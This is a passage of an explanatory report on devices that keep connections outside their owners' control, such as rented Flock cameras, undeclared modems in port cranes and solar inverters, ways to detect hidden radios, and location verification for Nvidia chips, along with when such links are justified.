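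In 2026, police themselves removed the Flock cameras in Grass Valley, California, and residents then saw a crew installing replacements. Flock said an automated maintenance system had triggered the work by mistake, according to CBS News' *Grass Valley police remove Flock cameras again after unexpected reinstallations*. The city had taken the cameras down before Flock had fully processed the cancellation.

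This is plausible and might explain Plymouth too. A camera stops sending data whether it has failed or a police officer has unplugged it, so a maintenance system will order a repair in both cases unless somebody has recorded the cancellation. The contractor's remark that the camera was "broken" fits this explanation well, but Flock had not commented when Feder published his report.

Automation is a weaker excuse in Dayton, Minnesota, because the city had explicitly told Flock not to complete any work orders. Flock had already faced complaints about reinstalled cameras in Evanston in September 2025, and a contractor was still replacing an unplugged camera in Plymouth nearly 14 months later. These accounts show that for more than a year, Flock failed to make sure that installers knew when a customer had cancelled. They contain no evidence that it deliberately reinstalled cameras to keep collecting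 data.

### What the modem caused and what the contract caused

The bus and the cameras both had connections that bypassed the networks of the public bodies using them. But Ruter owned its bus, according to a photo caption in Newsday, while the cities rented their cameras. Comparing them helps separate a technical loss of control, where the operator cannot see or block the connection, from a contractual one, where it has no legal right to touch the machine. The table shows how each problem might have changed if the public body had controlled the network or owned the machine.

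| Problem | If the traffic had crossed the public body's network | If the public body had owned the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Yutong could reach the bus's power controls | Ruter could have recorded and blocked the access | No change, because Ruter already owned the bus |
| At least one camera in Eugene stayed on | The city could have seen the uploads and blocked them | The city could have removed the camera, but would still have needed to know it was on |
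| Verona could not get its cameras removed | The city could have blocked uploads, but the cameras would have stayed up | The city could have taken them down without asking |
| Technicians reinstalled cameras in Cambridge and Dayton, Minnesota | With access control, the new cameras could not have sent data until the city admitted them | Flock would have had much less reason to send technicians |
| Flock gave Evanston's data to federal authorities | No change once the data had reached Flock | No change if the cameras still sent their data to Flock |

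The cameras' modems mattered most in Eugene. An administrator whose network carried the cameras' traffic could have checked the router's log on the day of the order to see whether all 57 had stopped transmitting. The administrator could also have blocked uploads, which would have kept new pictures out of Flock's database, though a camera might still have taken and stored them. Because the cameras used their own connections instead, the active one was discovered only several weeks later, by a resident.

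Verona's contract left the city feeling that it wasn't free to remove the cameras, and because they had their own modem, it had no reliable way to check whether they were off. If it could have done either, it would have had less need to cover them with bags. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rogelberg that cities had signed contracts without realising that they "lacked legal or technical mechanisms" to force a shutdown.

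The reinstallations in Cambridge, Dayton and Plymouth had much more to do with leasing and poor administration than with the cameras' own network connections. A company that owns a camera on a public street expects to repair it, and its technicians can reach it without entering a city building. The same thing could have happened with cameras that used the city's own cable, though the city might have noticed sooner.

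Because Ruter owned the bus, it could take it out of service, drive it inside a mountain, let experts examine it and plan a firewall for its connection. A city renting a camera might need Flock's permission just to take it off the pole. Even as the owner, though, Ruter needed the test to find out what the SIM could reach, and it could control that access only by adding a new safeguard to the bus.

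## How can an undeclared radio be found, and how often has one been?

The cities that rented Flock's street cameras knew the cameras had modems, because Flock advertised the mobile connection. The buyer of a solar inverter or a port crane may not know whether it has one. If the manufacturer left a radio out of the documents, she has to find it before she can learn what it does. She can start by checking the label, then move on to methods that need a laboratory or a mobile operator's help.

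### Labels and filings

In the United States, a product with a radio transmitter generally needs approval from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and carries an identifier called an FCC ID. Anyone can look up the ID in the FCC's public database to see the radio's frequencies, its test reports and often photographs of the circuit board. If the manufacturer bought a ready-made cellular module, the label usually also reads "Contains FCC ID" and the module's number. If a cleaning robot's manual mentions only Wi-Fi but its FCC filing lists LTE frequencies, the owner has found an undeclared modem without opening the robot.

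A filing shows which radios the manufacturer told the FCC about, but not whether they are active. A company that wanted to hide a modem could leave it out of the filing too.

A missing FCC ID is hard to interpret because a product without a radio doesn't need one. projectfinance.law's *Foreign Inverter Ban*, a set of lawyers' questions and answers, describes inverters that have no radio but may connect through a separate gateway with its own FCC ID. An owner who read only the inverter's label would miss the radio in the gateway.

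### Opening the case

In a teardown, an engineer opens the device and identifies the parts. A cellular module is usually a flat, metal-covered square about the size of a postage stamp, with its maker's name and a serial number on top. The engineer also looks for a SIM slot, an eSIM chip and an antenna.

The antenna is the hardest part to hide, because its size depends on the wavelength. A simple quarter-wave antenna is about 9 centimetres long at 800 megahertz and 4 centimetres at 1,800. A designer can fold it into a strip on the circuit board. But a closed metal case would block most of the signal, so a device with one usually needs an external antenna or a plastic window in the case.

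A teardown gives the best evidence that a radio is present, even if the modem is dormant, but it doesn't show whether the radio has ever transmitted. An engineer can miss a modem that shares a chip with the main processor, and one opened unit is weak evidence about the others if the factory changed the board between batches. Opening a device may void its warranty, and an inverter's capacitors can hold a dangerous charge after someone disconnects it.

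### Measuring power

A cellular modem typically draws around 2 watts while transmitting at full strength. Those bursts are easy to see with a meter in a small sensor that otherwise runs on thousandths of a watt. They are hard to spot in a solar inverter that handles 5 kilowatts, because 2 watts is 0.04 percent of the total and a passing cloud would change the reading far more. An engineer can instead open the inverter and measure the current to the suspected module alone.

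The bursts show when a modem is active, but their length gives only a rough idea of how much it sends, because a modem with bad reception takes longer to send the same message. The meter can't show where the data goes.

The low-power mobile standards let a module sleep for up to 413 days between contacts with the network. A week of measurements could easily miss such a module, and would miss a modem with no power.

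### Listening on site

Mobile devices transmit on known frequencies. An engineer can walk towards a machine with a portable spectrum analyser, which displays the signal strength at each frequency, and see whether the bursts of signal get stronger. The engineer can't tell from the signal where the data goes.

In a busy office, dozens of phones use the same frequencies as the hidden modem, so the engineer would do better to come at night, when fewer phones are around. Phones and connected cars pass a roadside sign all day, but the engineer can look for a signal that stays in place after they have gone.

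A survey can miss a radio that rarely transmits. If a device sends one short message a day at a random hour, a one-hour survey has about a 4 percent chance of detecting it.

Permanent sensors deal with the timing problem. Bastille, a company that sells them, claims in *The Gap in Your Network Map* (2026) that its system listens continuously, detects LTE and 5G devices and locates them inside a building. That is plausible, since a modem has to emit a radio signal to send anything. But Bastille gives no detection rate, false-alarm rate or location error, and a buyer should ask for all three.

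Bastille's main example is a 2025 attack on a bank. Intruders connected a Raspberry Pi, a small cheap computer, to the same network switch as a cash machine and controlled it through a 4G modem, which bypassed the bank's firewalls. The attack shows how useful a hidden modem can be to an intruder. It is weaker evidence for Bastille's product, because Bastille doesn't claim that radio sensing exposed the device. The intruders also brought the modem themselves, so the case isn't evidence of what manufacturers leave out of their documents.

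### Shielded tests

Shielding keeps signals from other people's phones out of the measurement. But a modem normally listens for a base station before it transmits, so a tester who only blocks outside signals may detect nothing. She also has to provide a small base station inside the shield, as the researchers who examined two Teslas did.

When the device tries to join, it normally reveals which operator issued its SIM. It usually won't finish connecting, because the SIM also checks the network's identity and the tester doesn't have the secret key needed to pass. To measure how much traffic there is and where it goes, she needs the operator's help or a SIM of her own that the device will accept. Even then, encryption would normally hide the content.

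A shielded test also shows how the machine behaves offline. Ruter tested a bus inside a mountain on the same principle.

A modem with no subscription normally doesn't try to register, so this test would miss it. The test would also miss a modem whose software waits for a particular date, place or command.

### Mobile operators' records

A mobile operator records the SIM, the module's serial number, the cell, the times and the amount of data for every device that uses its network. The first eight digits of the serial number identify the model of module. An operator could search for modules of one model that have stayed in the same cell for a year, which would exclude nearly all phones and cars.

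These records are the most informative source on an active modem, but a modem that has never connected leaves none. The owner is rarely the subscriber and has no general right to see the records, though police and security agencies can often demand them. If the SIM is roaming, the company that knows the destination may be in another country. A serial number from a teardown makes any request for the records much easier.

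| Method | Presence | Activity | Volume | Destination | Content | When it misses a radio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels and filings | If the manufacturer told the regulator | No | No | No | No | The manufacturer left it out, or it is in a separate gateway |
| Teardown | Yes | No | No | No | No | The modem shares a chip with the processor, or other units differ |
| Power measurement | Indirectly | Yes | Roughly | No | No | The modem is asleep or unpowered, or the machine uses far more power |
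| Listening on site | While it transmits | Yes | Roughly | No | No | The modem is dormant or rarely transmits, or many phones are nearby |
| Shielded test with a base station | If it tries to connect | Yes | With the operator's help or a SIM the tester controls | With the same help | Only if unencrypted | The modem has no subscription, or waits for a date, place or command |
| Operator's records | Once it has connected | Yes | Yes | Often | Only if unencrypted | The modem has never connected |

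Only filings and teardowns can reveal a dormant modem, and a dishonest manufacturer can leave it out of the filings. Public claims about hidden radios therefore depend heavily on whether somebody opened the equipment and how much that person has published.

### Modems on port cranes

In early 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that a congressional inquiry had found over a dozen cellular modems on Chinese-built cranes at American ports. The ports had more than 200 Chinese-made cranes, nearly 80 percent of the total, and the dominant manufacturer was the state-owned company ZPMC (Lim, 2024, *The Chinese company at the center of Biden's crane concerns*).

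WTTL's *Port Crane Drama Escalates* quotes a letter from the House committees that ran the inquiry. The committees wrote that the modems were not part of any contract between the ports and ZPMC, and that they had been "unable to verify a timeline for installation or their intended purpose". Some port staff told the committees that they believed the modems were for maintenance, monitoring or collecting usage data.

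Press accounts went further. The House Homeland Security Committee's *What They Are Saying* (2024), a collection of coverage of the committees' final report, includes one article that says the modems arrived in some cases without the port authorities' knowledge. That may well be true even though some staff had an explanation, because they could have worked it out afterwards. Another article, from the *New York Post*, calls the modems "intelligence gathering equipment", a purpose the committees had been unable to establish when they wrote their letter.

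ZPMC replied that it "strictly adheres" to the laws of the countries where it works, and that such reports could mislead the public. The American Association of Port Authorities said it knew of no security breach involving the cranes. Its general counsel, Cary Davis, told reporters there was "no smoke in this story", Lim reports. After the committees published their final report in September, the association again said there had been "no known security breaches", according to AJOT's *AAPA responds to port security joint House Homeland China Select report*.

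The Coast Guard's evidence partly supports both sides. Rear Admiral John Vann told a House committee that the Coast Guard had found no malware or "trojan horse type software", according to The Maritime Executive's *Ports Provide Context Refuting Overblown Reports of "Chinese Spy Cranes"* (2024). He had also told reporters that the cranes' built-in remote programming made them "vulnerable to exploitation".

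None of those who replied denied that the modems existed. They addressed whether anyone had misused the cranes, and on that point the ports have the stronger argument. Even the committees, in their final report as quoted by Schuler (2024) in *House Committee Warns of Chinese Cranes Threat to U.S. Port Security*, warned of what ZPMC "could, if desired" do. The port association had an interest in playing the matter down because, by its own account, Chinese cranes cost about half as much as competing ones.

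The same report concluded that ZPMC had pressed port operators to let it keep remote access, according to The Watch (2024), a US Northern Command magazine. If ZPMC obtained that access openly, it had less need for a secret modem.

The crane figures don show how common undeclared modems are, because there is no published count of the cranes examined, and one crane may have had several modems. The figure of about 6 percent, from dividing a dozen modems by 200 cranes, is therefore not a reliable rate.

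### Inverters and batteries

An inverter converts the direct current from solar panels or batteries into the alternating current that the grid uses. Many inverters connect to the manufacturer for maintenance and updates. In May 2025, Reuters reported that American experts who take apart grid-connected equipment to check its security had found "rogue communication devices" in some Chinese inverters. The report, carried by the South African site TechCentral, relied on two unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said the devices could let someone bypass the utilities' firewalls.

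One of the two said that experts had also found undocumented devices, "including cellular radios", in batteries from several Chinese suppliers over the previous nine months. The report doesn't specify what kind of device was in the inverters. The type matters because Bluetooth is common in this equipment and reaches only a short distance. In *Undocumented Radios Found in Solar-Powered Devices*, Lemos quotes Reid Wightman of the security company Dragos, who says many larger lithium batteries come with a Bluetooth module for their management system. Wightman considers Bluetooth a low risk and cellular modems a greater one.

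The sources named no manufacturers and gave no numbers, and Reuters couldn't determine how many devices the experts had examined. In *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters* (2025), the security writer Bruce Schneier called the article "short on fact and long on innuendo", which is harsh but reasonable. A reader commented on the same page that cellular radios in America have to connect to American mobile networks, whose operators could see the connections. Searching for them would be a good test of the more alarming version of the story, at least for radios that are active, but no operator appears to have published such a search.

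Some later accounts added details to the Reuters report. Tarnopolsky (2025), in *Rogue Communication Modules in Solar Inverters*, attributes the discovery of concealed SIM-card slots to Reuters. He also writes that technicians at several American solar farms traced unexpected LTE connections to the inverters, and that teardowns confirmed "factory-installed backdoors". The Reuters report, as carried by TechCentral, contains none of this. Tarnopolsky works for Radiflow, which sells monitoring for industrial networks. He offers no evidence of his own, so his article is not an independent second source.

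### The highway warning

On 20 August 2025, the US Federal Highway Administration sent out a four-page security note about solar-powered road equipment, according to TimesLIVE's *US warns hidden radios may be embedded in solar-powered highway infrastructure* (2025), a Reuters report. The agency warned of undocumented cellular radios in "certain foreign-manufactured power inverters" and battery management systems, which power signs, traffic cameras, weather stations and vehicle chargers. It advised road authorities to list their inverters, scan them with spectrum analysers, and disable or remove any undocumented radios.

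The Department of Transportation said the official warning "summarises public and unclassified reporting", which may include the Reuters article from May, so the warning may not be independent confirmation of that article. The warning also cited federal and state reports and national-level assessments, so it may rest on other evidence, but outsiders can't tell how much of that evidence is independent.

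Uri Sadot, who runs the solar security company SolarDefend, told the trade publication pv magazine that nobody had yet published a well-documented teardown of an inverter with an illicit communication device. "So the burden of proof has not yet been met," he said. His scepticism is more persuasive because his company benefits when people take solar security seriously.

The advice was sensible, though the evidence was thin. A road authority that follows it should scan each site repeatedly, because a short scan would probably miss a radio that transmits once a day.

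### The Danish circuit boards

Also in May 2025, the industry group Green Power Denmark said that a routine examination had revealed unexplained components on imported circuit boards. Jacobsen and McFarlane of Reuters report that the boards were meant for energy supply equipment. The group's technical director, Jørgen Christensen, said the extra parts might be there because the boards were designed for several purposes. He didn't know whether anyone had bad intentions, but insisted that the parts should not be there.

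The group paused its work with the supplier and informed the authorities, according to DK Havenergi. It later said the case was unrelated to solar inverters or the American reports, pv magazine reported.

Christensen declined to describe what the components could do, so they may not have been radios. This case shouldn't count as a discovery of an undeclared radio unless the investigators publish more. It does show why it's useful to examine boards before installation, when an engineer can do so without taking a working machine out of service.

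### The Department of Energy's inspection

In response to the media reports, the US Department of Energy had its national laboratories inspect about 30 inverters. The department found "no definitive evidence of intentionally introduced malicious wireless functionality" in them. Two differed from their official documents, and the department judged both differences "non-malicious and non-intentional". Its analysis, dated 20 January 2026, went to parts of the energy industry but not to the public. Groom reported on it for Reuters on 10 February.

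The department also gave an innocent reason for such differences, according to pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices*. Documents that describe a product "as built" often list only the activated communication features. If several models share a circuit board, for example, the manuals for some may leave out a modem that is switched off.

Kate Johnson of Dragos similarly told Lemos that many manufacturers buy parts that include cellular modems "with no intention to use that functionality". EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, warns that an inverter's communications may not be documented or visible to its user. These explanations make the mismatches much less sinister, but the buyer still needs to know about a modem that somebody could activate remotely.

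The inspection is better evidence than the anonymous reports because it includes counts of the devices examined and the mismatches found. The American government had also been trying to reduce its reliance on Chinese equipment, so it had little reason to play down a malicious find. But the department hasn't published its methods, so outsiders can't check how thoroughly the laboratories looked.

The result doesn't contradict the Reuters report from May, because some inverters could have contained unexplained devices with an innocent purpose. The inspection covered only inverters, so the claim about cellular radios in batteries remains neither confirmed nor refuted.

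### What 30 inverters can prove

Suppose the laboratories chose 30 inverters at random and would have recognised any malicious radio. If a share *p* of all inverters contained one, the chance of finding none in 30 would be (1 − *p*)³⁰. The table gives this chance for several values of *p*.

| Share of inverters with a malicious radio | Chance that all 30 are clean |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97% |
| 1% | 74% |
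| 2% | 55% |
| 5% | 21% |
| 10% | 4% |

The highest rate that fits the result at 95 percent confidence is the value of *p* at which the chance of finding no malicious radios is 5 percent. That value is 9.5 percent. A common shortcut, the "rule of three", divides 3 by the sample size and gives 10 percent. The inspection is therefore good evidence that malicious radios are not in a fifth of all inverters, but it can't rule out one in twenty. To bring the limit down to 1 percent, the laboratories would need to inspect about 300 inverters and find no malicious radios in any of them.

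The two mismatches are 6.7 percent of the sample. The standard exact method for small samples gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.8 to 22 percent, so inverters that differ from their documents could be rare or quite common.

Even a low rate of malicious radios could endanger a power grid. Experts told Reuters that controlling 3 to 4 gigawatts could cause widespread disruption in Europe, TechCentral reports. The European Solar Manufacturing Council, which represents competitors of the Chinese companies, says over 200 gigawatts of European solar capacity is linked to Chinese-made inverters. On those figures, an attacker would need to control about 2 percent of that capacity. If 2 percent of inverters had a malicious radio, a random sample of 30 would more likely than not include none of them.

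The calculation is also generous, because the sample was probably not random. The department was following up on media reports, so the laboratories may have chosen suspicious models, which would make problems look more common than they are. Or they may have used inverters they already owned or could borrow from utilities. Utilities that lend equipment for inspection may well buy carefully, which would make problems look less common than they are.

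Inverters of the same model also tend to share a circuit board, so they aren't independent samples. If the 30 were three units each of ten models, and units of the same model were identical, the laboratories would have tested only ten designs. Finding all ten clean would still be consistent with malicious radios in up to 26 percent of designs. An attacker could also alter only the units that went to one customer, and a general sample would almost certainly miss them.

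The laboratories may also have missed a malicious radio. If their inspection would catch one only half the time, the 10 percent limit rises to about 19 percent. The department's phrase "no definitive evidence" doesn't rule this out, and its recommendation that the industry carry out detailed firmware analysis suggests that inspecting the hardware isn't always enough.

### What should an owner conclude?

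An owner can expect some of her equipment to contain a radio that its documents don't mention, probably for an unused feature. There is no publicly documented case of a manufacturer hiding a cellular radio in an inverter, battery or crane to attack its owner. That is reassuring, but it would be stronger evidence if more people had looked and published what they found.

An owner who finds an undeclared radio should ask the manufacturer what it is for, whether it has power and a subscription, and who can activate it. Until she gets a good answer, she can remove any SIM or have an engineer disconnect the modem or its antenna. She should first check that this won't disable a safety function. A part number alone doesn't justify accusing the supplier of espionage.

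How hard an owner should look for an undeclared radio depends on what they own. A solar farm with 200 inverters often has only one or two models, and an undeclared radio is likely to be in every unit of a model or in none. The operator would learn far more from opening one unit of each model, and another when a new batch arrives, than from reading 200 labels. A homeowner with a single inverter can just check the FCC ID.

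For most owners, the connection described in the manual deserves more attention than a hypothetical hidden one. Sadot told pv magazine that manufacturers don't need rogue devices to control large amounts of solar power, because they already service home and small commercial inverters over the internet. The FCC's *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) quotes the American government's reasons for restricting foreign inverters in 2026, which also concern remote connectivity and the supply chain.

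## When is a connection outside the owner's control justified?

American officials worry about remote connections in inverters, but a device can also use that kind of connection to call an ambulance. Montgomery and Burnham want Chinese modules out of American equipment, yet they write that doing without cellular modules altogether "is not an option" and call the risks "so far, hypothetical".

Manufacturers have good reasons to keep a link to their products. But each reason justifies a particular kind of link, which is often more limited than the one the product has.

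### When the owner can't or won't act

A driver knocked unconscious in a crash can't call for help, and a car on a country road is far from any network its owner runs. The European Union has therefore required new car models to include automatic emergency calling, known as eCall, since 2018. The data message eCall sends is only 140 bytes. The Toyota owner who removed a modem gave up this kind of protection.

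Emergency calling alone doesn't justify a carmaker keeping a car's modem online all day. The eCall standard provides for a modem that registers with a mobile network only when there is an emergency or a test, and then stays registered for some hours so that the emergency centre can call back.

Urgent safety fixes are a second good reason, because many owners don't act on warnings. American regulators have estimated that about a quarter of recalled cars never get the repair. An owner's inaction can also harm other people. In 2016, the Mirai malware took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and video recorders, and its operators used them to knock major websites offline. Most owners had no reason to act because they didn't notice anything wrong.

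A device needs to receive update data only when there is something to fix. It can check the manufacturer's digital signature before installing an update, so the owner could watch the update arrive without being able to alter it. It is harder to say whether she should be able to refuse it. A regulator has a much better case for setting a deadline to fix a car's faulty brakes than to patch a speaker, because the unpatched car endangers everyone on the road, while the unpatched speaker mostly harms its owner.

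Some customers have no usable network where the device operates, such as in a farmer's field or on a lamp post. This justifies a modem, but it doesn't explain why the manufacturer should hold the SIM contract. The manufacturer's best argument is convenience, because it can buy service in bulk and few households want to manage a separate mobile contract for their lawnmower. But a company with 200 machines may well prefer to hold the contract itself.

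Manufacturers also monitor equipment under warranty. A company that has promised to repair a battery for ten years wants to know when the battery overheats, and an owner who has overloaded it has a motive to hide that. A daily or monthly report would usually be enough, and the manufacturer wouldn't need to send commands, but it needs to be confident that the owner hasn't changed the readings.

### The tractors from Melitopol

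In spring 2022, Russian troops took 27 machines worth almost $5 million from a John Deere dealership in Melitopol, an occupied city in southern Ukraine. They moved some of the machines more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where GPS last located them in the village of Zakhan Yurt. The thieves couldn't use them because somebody had locked them remotely. The original CNN report, which CTV News carried as *Russians plunder US$5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, relied on an unnamed Ukrainian businessman.

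Accounts differ on who locked the machines. The trade magazine Farm Equipment says the dealership, Agrotek, did it, while Montgomery and Burnham say John Deere did. Agrotek would probably have been protecting its own stock with a tool that the manufacturer supplied. John Deere, a company in Illinois, would have been disabling machines in a war zone even though it may no longer have owned them.

Montgomery and Burnham reasonably cite the lockout as an example of a vulnerability. A lock command works the same way whether the driver is a thief, a farmer in a dispute over a bill, or a farmer whose country has come under sanctions. An intruder who obtained the right credentials could also send the command.

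Lenders already use similar locks on their customers' cars. The *New York Times* reported in 2014 that about two million American cars had devices that lenders could use to keep the car from starting if the borrower fell behind on payments. Some borrowers said this had left them stranded. A lender has a real interest in recovering a car, but it doesn't need the power to disable one when somebody has to get to a hospital.

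The Melitopol case supports having a remote lock, but it doesn't show that the manufacturer should be able to use it without the owner's involvement. A lock that worked only after the owner reported a theft would have stopped the same thieves.

Thieves can also defeat a remote lock by disconnecting the antenna before the command arrives. To counter this, a manufacturer could make a tractor shut down after a week without contact. But that would also shut down the tractor of a farmer working in a valley with no signal, so the added protection against theft would make the machine less dependable for its owner.

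### Chips that report where they are

In all these cases except leasing, the connection is supposed to serve the owner, but sometimes somebody wants to check on the owner. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but a company in another country could buy them legally and pass them on. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that people are smuggling computers containing its chips into China.

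Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make such diversion easier to detect. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited the American calls for tracking and said American experts had described Nvidia's location and remote shutdown technology as mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 contained either technology.

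Nvidia replied with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Its chief security officer, David Reber, compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. The comparison was awkward because some lenders do keep a similar control over borrowers' cars. China's concern was also reasonable in principle, because a Chinese company that depends on American chips has the same reason to worry about remote shutdown as Oslo has with its Chinese buses.

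In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional monitoring software for data centres and repeated that its chips have no tracking hardware or kill switches. The software, now called Fleet Intelligence, reports temperatures, power use and errors so that operators can find failing chips. It can also help locate a chip. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require companies outside the United States that rent out its chips, known as "neoclouds", to use the software. The US Commerce Department uses the records in audits, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*.

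Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia's software already covers more than 100,000 chips, but that Nvidia has not said when non-US neoclouds will be required to use it. Nvidia introduced the tool as optional, and about a year later it is becoming compulsory for those companies. An owner of any connected product could take that as a warning, since the tool was optional under Nvidia's own policy, which Nvidia could change.

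### How a delay reveals a location

Fleet Intelligence uses data from the servers and the delay in their communications to check whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). In a delay check, a trusted computer at a known place sends the chip a random number and times the reply. If the signal travels at speed *v* and the round trip takes time *t*, the chip can be no farther away than *vt*/2.

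Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a computer in Singapore gets a reply from a chip 5 milliseconds after sending a signal, the chip is within 500 kilometres if the signal went by fibre, and within 750 even if it travelled at the full speed of light. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, so a reply from a chip there would take at least 17 milliseconds by any route, and at least 26 by fibre.

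An operator can delay a chip's reply but can't make the signal travel faster than light, so she can make the chip look farther away than it is, but not nearer. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is in the permitted region. A slow reply may only mean that the network is busy.

The chip must sign its reply with a secret key that never leaves it. Otherwise, a cheap server in Singapore could reply in place of a chip in Shenzhen. Nvidia's newer chips can produce such signatures. Nvidia says that for daily integrity checks, the software has the chip measure its own configuration and sign the result. A remote service then compares the measurements with the expected values and returns a pass or fail.

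This signed check works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on the older Hopper chips, although the software can monitor the health of Hopper chips. Nvidia's account also doesn't explain how the service ties a chip's signature to its location. Dorsey (2026) says in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a Heritage Foundation commentary, that delay-based checks have been demonstrated on Nvidia's H100, a Hopper chip. Hopper hardware can therefore probably support delay-based checks, even if Fleet Intelligence doesn't offer the signed check for it.

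Voltgrid News cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that such methods are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China but not one data centre from its neighbour. Nvidia says it will keep visiting customers' sites to check that the chips are still there.

The Nvidia chips have no modem, so their reports leave through the data centre's network, where the operator can log or block them. She can also read the reporting program's source code and save samples of its output. Nvidia says the program only reads data and can't change the computer's settings. If the operator blocks the reports, Nvidia has a reason to visit. So the people checking her don't need a connection that bypasses her network, even when she is a suspect.

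An honest operator may welcome the check. Since November 2026, exporting advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries has required an American licence. Richard Rudometkin, who runs sales at a supplier with customers in Malaysia, called the new rules "another hurdle" but said his company would adopt Nvidia's software if that helped customers get approval (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

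### What the Chip Security Act would require

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The committee's version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a way of verifying whether exported chips have gone to forbidden destinations. The department could choose location checks that the chips reply to, periodic inspections, or inventories.

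The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had said privately, though never in writing, that they could meet the mandates, according to a summary of the interview in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine, but its decision to impose its own tool makes Foster's account more believable.

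One clause in the bill prevents anyone from reading the bill as *requiring* mechanisms that could hinder a chip, such as a kill switch. A manufacturer could still add one voluntarily under that clause. Supporters therefore go too far when they say the bill bans kill switches, as Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* does when it quotes the clause.

In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random. An operator who knew the date could move chips back into the building for the day. This is a good objection, and it means inspectors need to keep the date of the next inspection secret from the owner, though she can know that inspections happen and what they involve.

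Faisal reports that Senator Tim Scott agreed on 3 December 2026 to let the bill be added to the annual defence bill. He was the last lawmaker whose approval this required. As of 4 December, the bill was not yet law.

Foster also plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced chips. The licence would have to be verified before a chip could connect. The issuer could stop an owner from using her chip by refusing to renew the licence, whereas a location report only gives evidence about her. If the bill becomes law, China's question about remote shutdown will be much harder to dismiss.

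### The driver who doesn't hold the account

A car's legal owner, the holder of its app account and its driver may be three different people. If an abusive partner holds the account, he can use the manufacturer's connection to see where the driver has gone. If he also owns the car, giving the owner more control over the connection would make the problem worse.

State laws on disconnecting an abuser from a car differ in what proof they require from a survivor whose name isn't on the title. New York accepts proof that she was married to the abuser when the car was bought or leased, along with her written statement that she is a victim. California requires legal title, a divorce decree or a court order giving her the car, according to IAPP. In California, she may therefore have to go to court first if the car is in her husband's name.

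Requiring documents burdens survivors but also protects them. In 2024, the digital rights group EFF objected to drafts of the California legislation that would have had carmakers cut access first and receive supporting documents up to seven days later. An abuser could have falsely accused the survivor and locked her out of her own car's account for up to a week. The final law requires proof with the request, which addresses much of that objection.

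EFF also opposed letting anyone in the car turn off tracking without verification, because a child, a thief or an abuser kidnapping someone could do it. California kept the unverified switch. It may be the only protection that works in time for a survivor who has to leave immediately and has no documents. But it also makes stolen cars harder to recover, and a better design can't completely remove that conflict.

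### What would survive if the owner could watch?

Encryption hides a message, while a digital signature shows who sent it and that nobody has changed it. A device could sign its reports with a key locked inside a chip and give the owner a readable copy. If she changed even one digit of a report, the manufacturer's check would fail. A fresh random number in each exchange would stop her from passing off an old report as new. She could still fool a sensor, for example by cooling a battery's thermometer, but hiding the traffic from her wouldn't prevent that either.

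The table applies this arrangement to each purpose. It assumes that the owner can see the traffic but not forge it.

| Purpose | When it needs a link | Direction | What needs protection | Does it still work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency calls | After a crash | Outgoing, plus a voice call | Very little | Yes |
| Urgent safety fixes | When there is a fix | Incoming | The update, against alteration | Yes |
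| Service without a local network | While the service is in use | Depends on the service | Nothing that requires secrecy from the owner | Yes |
| Warranty monitoring | Daily or monthly | Outgoing | The readings, against alteration | Yes |
| Recovering stolen equipment | Regularly | Location out, lock command in | The tracker, against discovery by the thief | Yes, if the thief can't see the owner's copy |
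| Recovering leased equipment | Regularly | Location out, lock command in | The tracker, against removal by the customer | Mostly, though the customer knows about the tracking |
| Checking where chips are | Occasionally | A challenge in, a signed reply out | The chip's key, and the dates of inspections | Yes |
| Protecting an abuse survivor | She needs location access cut off | Neither | Her location, against the account holder | No, if the owner's copy includes her location |
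| Covert police surveillance | During the investigation | Mostly outgoing | The surveillance itself, against discovery | No |

Police surveillance is the clearest legitimate purpose that depends on secrecy from the owner. In 2003, a US appeals court ruled against the FBI over orders that made a telematics company let agents listen through a car's emergency microphone, but mainly because the eavesdropping disabled the emergency service. Courts can authorise such surveillance case by case, so it doesn't justify hiding all owners' traffic from them.

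Carmakers would probably no longer be able to sell driving data the way they did. General Motors' and Hyundai's deals with data companies worked partly because few drivers knew about them. A driver who could read the reports could still agree to share them, perhaps for a lower insurance premium.

To protect a survivor of domestic abuse, the owner's copy of the data a car sends has to leave out other people's journeys. It could show that the car sent a 100-byte location report to the manufacturer at 9:14, but not the location itself. The owner could then check how often the car reports without learning where the survivor went.

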